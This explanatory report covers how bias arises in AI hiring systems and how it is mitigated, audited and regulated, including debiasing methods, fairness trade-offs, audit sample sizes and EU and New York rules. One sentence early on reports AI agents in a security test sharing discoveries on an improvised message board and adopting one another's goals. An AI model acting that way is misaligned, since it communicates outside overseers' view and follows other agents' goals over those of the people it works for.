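An employer usually knows much more about applicants than a group name, and Wu and colleagues' refugee experiment suggests that relevant details weaken this kind of bias. Employers also get results more slowly. A firm may need a year to find out whether a new employee is good, so it might hire from several groups before it has a record that could mislead it. But the same delay makes a false impression slower to correct.

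With real groups, existing stereotypes may matter more than luck. Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates, and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with those groups. GPT-4o's index was 1.52 when it answered directly. But its allocations varied much less between games than they had with invented groups, which suggests that the model was mostly applying associations from its training. A bias learned from experience is easier to detect, and perhaps more likely to arise, when a model starts with no stereotype, such as about applicants from two unfamiliar colleges.

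Other features of the games are becoming more realistic. Developers now build agents that remember earlier decisions and act on them with little supervision. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash play through a common agent framework, which lets a model reason and use tools, the models still scored 1.11 and 1.42. Agents can also influence one another without anyone intending it. Caticha and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, working on separate tasks in a security test, exchanged discoveries on an improvised message board and adopted one another's goals. The incident didn't involve social groups, but it shows that agents given separate tasks may still learn from one another.

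A chance bias probably does more harm when more decisions share it. If a thousand firms each use an assistant with its own memory, chance should favour different groups at different firms, and an applicant whom one firm rejects may do well at another. If the assistants share a record of past results, they may all reject the same people. Stanford University (2026) reports a study of hiring algorithms in real use that found bias against Black and Asian applicants, and signs that firms using the same vendor had repeatedly rejected some people. The report does not link these rejections to anything the algorithms learned in use, but a bias that did form in such a shared system could reduce an applicant's chances at many firms.

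## Correcting and testing the trained model

Cleaning the training data cannot prevent a bias that a hiring system develops later from its own decisions. Besides cleaning the data, developers can intervene during training, inside the finished model, when the system makes a decision and while it is in use. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) uses the standard names for three of these options. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing builds fairness into the training objective, and post-processing changes a trained model's outputs without changing the model.

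| Stage | Which returning bias it can reach | Who needs a recorded protected attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Proxies, skewed filtering, some inherited associations | Usually everyone in the training set, sometimes only a smaller test set |
| Training objective | Unequal learning, misleading cues that the developer has listed | Everyone in the training set, but nobody in use |
| Internal editing | Associations inherited from pre-training or a teacher model | The examples that locate the association |
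| Decision thresholds | Unequal scores from any source, if the recorded outcomes are sound | Every person the system judges |
| Monitoring in use | Feedback loops, new kinds of user, effects of updates | At least a sample of the people judged |

Most of these methods count a decision as correct if it matches the recorded label, so prejudiced labels have to be corrected separately.

### Removing selected training data

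Data cleaning can work well when the harmful material is easy to identify. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 language models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are".

The researchers then fine-tuned some of the models on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. In those models, the excess odds of a negative "they" sentence rose from 82% to 550%. To see whether curation would prevent this, they fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on versions of the posts with all, half or none of the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences. Removing one kind helped somewhat, and removing both kept the two biases close to or below the original model's level.

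This result is good evidence that fine-tuning data can cause a bias and that filtering can prevent it. But the filter removed the same two kinds of sentence that the test counted, so an indirect test might have found more hostility. And because "they" can refer to any group, the result does not show that filtering protects any particular group.

When the harmful examples are harder to recognise, a developer can use the trained model's errors to find them. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, do this in four steps:

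1. Estimate how much each training example helps or hurts the model on each example in a separate validation set.
2. Average these effects within each group, such as old women or young men.
3. Combine the group averages into one score, giving a group with loss ℓ a weight proportional to e^ℓ.
4. Remove every training example with a negative score, and retrain.

Suppose a photograph has an effect of +0.6 on old men and −0.4 on old women. The plain average is +0.1, so the photograph seems useful. But if the loss is 0.3 for old men and 1.2 for old women, the weights are 29% and 71%. The score is then −0.11, so the method removes the photograph.

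Jain and colleagues tested the method on celebrity faces labelled young or old. In the training set, most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. The table shows each model's accuracy on whichever of the four age and gender groups it classified least accurately.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% |
| Balancing by dropping photographs | Training and validation sets | 68.5% |
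| Balancing by resampling | Training and validation sets | 75.6% |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6% |
| D3M with automatically guessed groups | None | 76.0% |

D3M removed about 10,000 photographs, while balancing the groups would have meant removing 30,000. Many of the photographs it flagged had wrong labels, for instance where an annotator mistook platinum blond hair for grey, so some of the improvement probably came from discarding these errors. The method takes a lot of computation, since the researchers trained 100 models to estimate the effects.

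The last row needs some caution. Jain and colleagues point out that no method can protect every conceivable group without labels, because someone could always define a group made up of the model's errors. Guessing works only if the groups that matter also depend on distinctive training examples.

### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group optimisation replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

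minimise over models: the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g).

The version by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, works as follows:

1. Give every group an equal weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Take a training example and compute its loss.
3. Multiply the weight of its group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number that the developer chooses, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
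4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
5. Repeat with the next example.

Suppose groups A and B have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, η is 0.5, and each round uses one example from each group. After one round, the weights are 40% and 60%. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 12% and 88% after five rounds. In practice, the higher weight on B lowers its loss, so the weight then grows more slowly.

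Sagawa and colleagues used the method to train networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group, with the same penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |

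The new objective did not help on its own. The network had memorised the training photographs, so its loss was close to zero for every group and weighting the groups differently had almost no effect. The penalty, set to 1,000 times the usual strength, prevented memorisation. The network then had to accept more errors in one group to reduce them in another, and the objective determined the balance. Stopping the training early had a similar effect.

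A simpler alternative is to weight each group by the inverse of its size. For hair colour, this came fairly close, with a worst-group accuracy of 83.3% against 88.9% for a more carefully tuned version of worst-group optimisation. But in a task that required comparing the meaning of two sentences, fixed weights reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while worst-group optimisation reached 77.7%. Fixed weights depend only on a group's size, while worst-group optimisation adapts its weights to how hard each group is, and small groups are not always hard.

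The method's performance depends on its settings. Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, but Jain and colleagues obtained 72.5% when they ran the method for comparison. The method also protects only the groups on the developer's list.

### Pruning and unlearning

Other methods change a finished model without retraining it from scratch. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, looked for a less biased network inside a biased one. Their method, BISE, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains an on-off switch for each neuron or filter. The training aims for a remaining network that performs the task well, with rare groups weighted more heavily, and from which a critic, like those described earlier, cannot easily recover the unwanted attribute.

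In CivilComments, a model has to recognise toxic comments and tends to rely on whether a comment mentions a sensitive topic. BISE raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 59.6% to 80.4% with a validation set for choosing the best set of switches, but only to 67.9% without one. The network did contain a fairer part, but finding it depended heavily on good validation data.

In the compression experiment described earlier, pruning made errors worse for some groups. Pruning there was meant to shrink the model, whereas BISE chooses what to remove partly by how well the model performs on rare groups. A test with coloured digits suggests that accounting for rare groups matters more than hiding the attribute. The original network was 88.9% accurate on unbiased test images. Training the switches with extra weight on rare cases raised accuracy to 96.0%, and adding the critic to hide the attribute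 raised it only to 96.1%.

BISE was much less effective against two misleading cues at once. When each digit had two background colours and both pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%. Further training of the pruned network raised it to 13.7%. De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't work if the original model contains no suitable smaller network.

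In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose BiasUnlearn, which fine-tunes a model to make stereotyped sentences less likely and their opposites more likely. A third term in the loss keeps the model's output on unrelated text close to that of the original model. If the model starts to prefer the opposite of a stereotype, the method swaps the two sets of sentences.

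On StereoSet, where 50% is neutral, the method lowered the scores of four models from between 63% and 68% to between 50% and 52%, with little loss of language ability. Since the training sentences also came from StereoSet, the more informative test is CrowS-Pairs, which the method had not trained on. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

| | StereoSet, overall | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | CrowS-Pairs, religion |
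|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.2% | 63.0% | 54.7% | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuned only on the opposites of stereotypes | 47.6% | 58.8% | 54.1% | 71.4% |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.9% | 51.2% | 47.2% | 51.4% |

On StereoSet, the simpler method in the second row looks almost as good as BiasUnlearn. On the other benchmark, the simpler method barely changed the scores, while BiasUnlearn brought all three close to 50%. That result is better evidence than the StereoSet scores, although neither benchmark measures how a model would treat a job applicant.

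### Side effects on other biases

A developer who reduces one bias may increase another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing methods to ten language models, targeting gender, race, religion and profession bias one at a time. After each of the 160 experiments, they tested the model on all four categories of StereoSet.

Their main score combines bias with coherence, which is how often the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one:

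combined score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50,

where S is the percentage of stereotyped choices. The score improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6% of the experiments. It became significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on the other categories.

The combined score can fall even when bias falls, so these figures do not mean that bias rose in 31.5% of the checks. For example, if debiasing lowers S from 60% to 55% and coherence from 90% to 78%, the combined score falls from 72 to 70.2. If only stereotyped choices are counted, 78 of the 160 experiments reduced the targeted bias, though not always significantly. The most successful method, which edits a small part of the model's parameters, reduced it in 72.5% of its runs, and the least successful in 35%.

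The religion category was especially prone to side effects, both good and bad. But it has only 78 examples, so changing one answer moves the score by 1.3 points, and some of this instability may be noise.

Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent race, religion, gender and profession in overlapping ways, so editing one disturbs the others. That is plausible, but their results show only that this side effect is frequent, not that it is unavoidable. BiasUnlearn treated all four categories together and tracked the score for each, which may be why it avoided most of the damage. Developers who edit a single category should at least test the others.

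### Separate cut-offs for each group

A developer can also change how a model's scores become decisions without changing the model. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* proposes a separate cut-off for each group, set to meet one of two goals. Equal opportunity means accepting the same share of qualified people from each group. Equalised odds also requires accepting the same share of unqualified people from each group.

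The procedure starts with people whose true outcomes the developer knows. Suppose there are 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people in each of two groups, and the model has scored them all.

| Cut-off | Group A: qualified accepted | Group A: unqualified accepted | Group B: qualified accepted | Group B: unqualified accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| 70 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
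| 60 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 35 |

The developer then compares pairs of cut-offs, keeps those that meet the chosen goal and picks the pair with the fewest errors:

| Goal | Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy with one cut-off | 70 | 70 | 77.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 70 | 60 | 76.25% |
| Equalised odds | 80 | 70 | 75% |

With a single cut-off, the system accepts 80% of qualified people in A and only 60% in B. Lowering B's cut-off to 60 closes this gap but accepts more unqualified people from B. Equalised odds closes the gaps for both qualified and unqualified people, but it does so by rejecting 20 more qualified people from A, without benefiting anyone in B. A developer who reports only that the gap is zero would hide whether it was closed by accepting more people from B or by rejecting more from A.

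With real scores, cut-offs rarely give two groups exactly the same error rates, so equalised odds may require some random decisions. For example, the system could accept everyone in group A with a score of at least 80 and half of those between 70 and 79, chosen by lot. That would accept 70 qualified and 15 unqualified people, halfway between two rows of the first table. Two people in A with the same score could then get different decisions.

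Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether more sophisticated methods do better than adjusting a model's cut-offs, as many researchers had assumed. They compared 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, in tasks such as predicting income. Earlier comparisons had often been unfair because the competing methods started from different models or allowed different amounts of remaining inequality. Cruz and Hardt therefore first chose the most accurate cut-offs for every model, ignoring fairness, to find the model with the most informative scores. They then adjusted that model's cut-offs to reach each level of equality.

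The adjusted model matched or beat every other method at every level. Two methods that cleaned the data before training gave particularly poor trade-offs between accuracy and equality. The result is strong for large tables of data, where standard methods already produce nearly optimal scores, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Cut-offs also can't add information to a score. If a model's scores barely separate qualified from unqualified people in one group, moving the cut-off only trades one kind of error for another.

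The larger obstacle is that the system must know each person's group when it decides. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the original method assumes this information is correct. American employers also largely cannot use the method in hiring, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to use different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. They can more easily change how they train a model than set different cut-offs for different groups.

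### Why fairness measures conflict

No choice of cut-offs can satisfy every measure of fairness, even when everyone's group is known with certainty. The best-known dispute about this concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

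Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. Four quantities describe the predictions for a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool rates high-risk.

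They always satisfy the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 30% and 50%, and the model has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 500 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (80%) | 240 | 400 |
| Everyone rated high-risk, if 80% of them reoffend | 300 | 500 |
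| Wrongly rated high-risk | 60 | 100 |
| People who do not reoffend | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 60/700 = 8.6% | 100/500 = 20% |

No adjustment to the model can make the two false positive rates equal while PPV and FNR stay at these values. If both groups instead had, for example, an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, PPV would be 77% in the first group and 89% in the second, so a high-risk rating would be more likely to be correct for someone in the second group. Requiring the tool to rate the same share of each group as high-risk would conflict with these measures in further ways.

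In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The gap ProPublica found was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

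The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Where the police patrol may bias the recorded base rates. The equation applies to whatever the dataset counts as reoffending, so it can't show that the difference between the groups is real.

The choice between measures therefore depends on what happens to the people affected. Suppose a high-risk rating means a three-year sentence and a low-risk rating means a one-year sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, members of the second group in the table would serve 2.7 months longer on average (24 months × 11.4 percentage points), which is a strong reason to care about false positives. If the rating instead gave people access to a support programme, the false negative rate might matter more.

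### How many cases an audit needs

Once an auditor has chosen a measure, the test needs enough people to detect a gap. A common standard is a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates.

| Rates | Gap | People per group |
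|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | 10 points | 400 |
| Near 50% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| Near 50% | 2 points | 10,000 |
| 10% and 12% | 2 points | 3,800 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many people, so a small audit that finds no significant gap is weak evidence that none exists. With 400 people per group and rates near 50%, the margin of error for the gap is about 7 points, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a real gap of up to about 7 points in either direction.

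To measure an error rate such as how often a system rejects qualified applicants, an auditor can use only the applicants who are qualified. If a fifth of applicants are qualified, the auditor needs 2,000 applicants from each group to get 400 qualified ones per group.

Separate tests for sex and race can miss bias against combined groups, such as Black women. Suppose a system accepts 30% of Black women, 70% of white women, 70% of Black men and 30% of white men, and the four groups are equal in size. It accepts 50% of women, men, Black people and white people, so separate tests would show no difference. But testing combined groups makes the shortage of data worse. If one group makes up 1% of applicants, an audit needs about 40,000 applicants to include 400 of its members. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance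 of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the system treats everyone equally.

Auditors need fewer cases if they test each one twice, for example by submitting each CV once under a man's name and once under a woman's. If the decision favours the man in 4% of pairs and the woman in 2%, detecting this 2-point gap takes about 1,200 pairs. Testing separate applicants would take 10,000 per group, because differences between their CVs add noise.

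A name swap measures only the effect of the name, so it misses a penalty for a women's college or a particular hobby. Auditors also need indirect tests like those described earlier, with realistic job descriptions. They still need to test with real applicants, because no one can list every proxy in advance.

### Testing again after an update

An audit describes one version of a system, used in one way. A developer who compresses the model, changes the prompt or switches to a newer model can alter the gap in selection rates between groups without touching the training data. Even an update that changes 3% of all decisions can move the gap between two groups of equal size by 6 percentage points. Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes such changes easier to detect because, as with paired CVs, differences between cases don't affect the comparison.

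Some of the test cases should stay hidden from the developer. Once somebody has trained a model on StereoSet, as Liu and colleagues did, a good StereoSet score is much weaker evidence that the model is fair. The hidden cases also need replacing periodically because the applicants and the jobs change.

Monitoring can detect a gap in selection rates once enough decisions have accumulated. Error rates take longer to measure, and an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The employer can get some of this missing information by hiring a small random share of the applicants just below the cut-off. This also gives a learning system the kind of exploration that weakened bias in the hiring games.

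### Rules for data and rules for outcomes

The European Union's AI Act regulates both the data and the system. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will shape its future inputs.

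Neither article sets a maximum gap between groups. It is also unclear whether the rule on feedback loops would cover systems like the language models in the hiring game, which learned without any change to their parameters.

These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026. The rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists employment among the uses with the earlier date. Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, on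 quality management.

The amendment makes it easier for auditors to compare groups. This requires sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, whose use European data protection law restricts. (Sex and age are not in this category.) The new *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) reproduces the exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the permission also extends, under strict safeguards, to those who provide or use other AI systems.

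New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested its outcomes within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

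Such an audit can reveal a returning bias whatever its source, because it doesn't depend on how the developer cleaned the data. But the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require auditors to compare error rates. An auditor may also leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is statistically sensible but can exclude the smallest combined groups. A yearly test can miss a bias that appears after an update between tests.

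American federal law goes further in one respect. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a practice with unequal effects even if it did not intend to discriminate, subject to the business-need defence mentioned earlier. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing such disparate-impact rules. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants kept their right to sue, but they were left with more of the work of finding and proving a gap.
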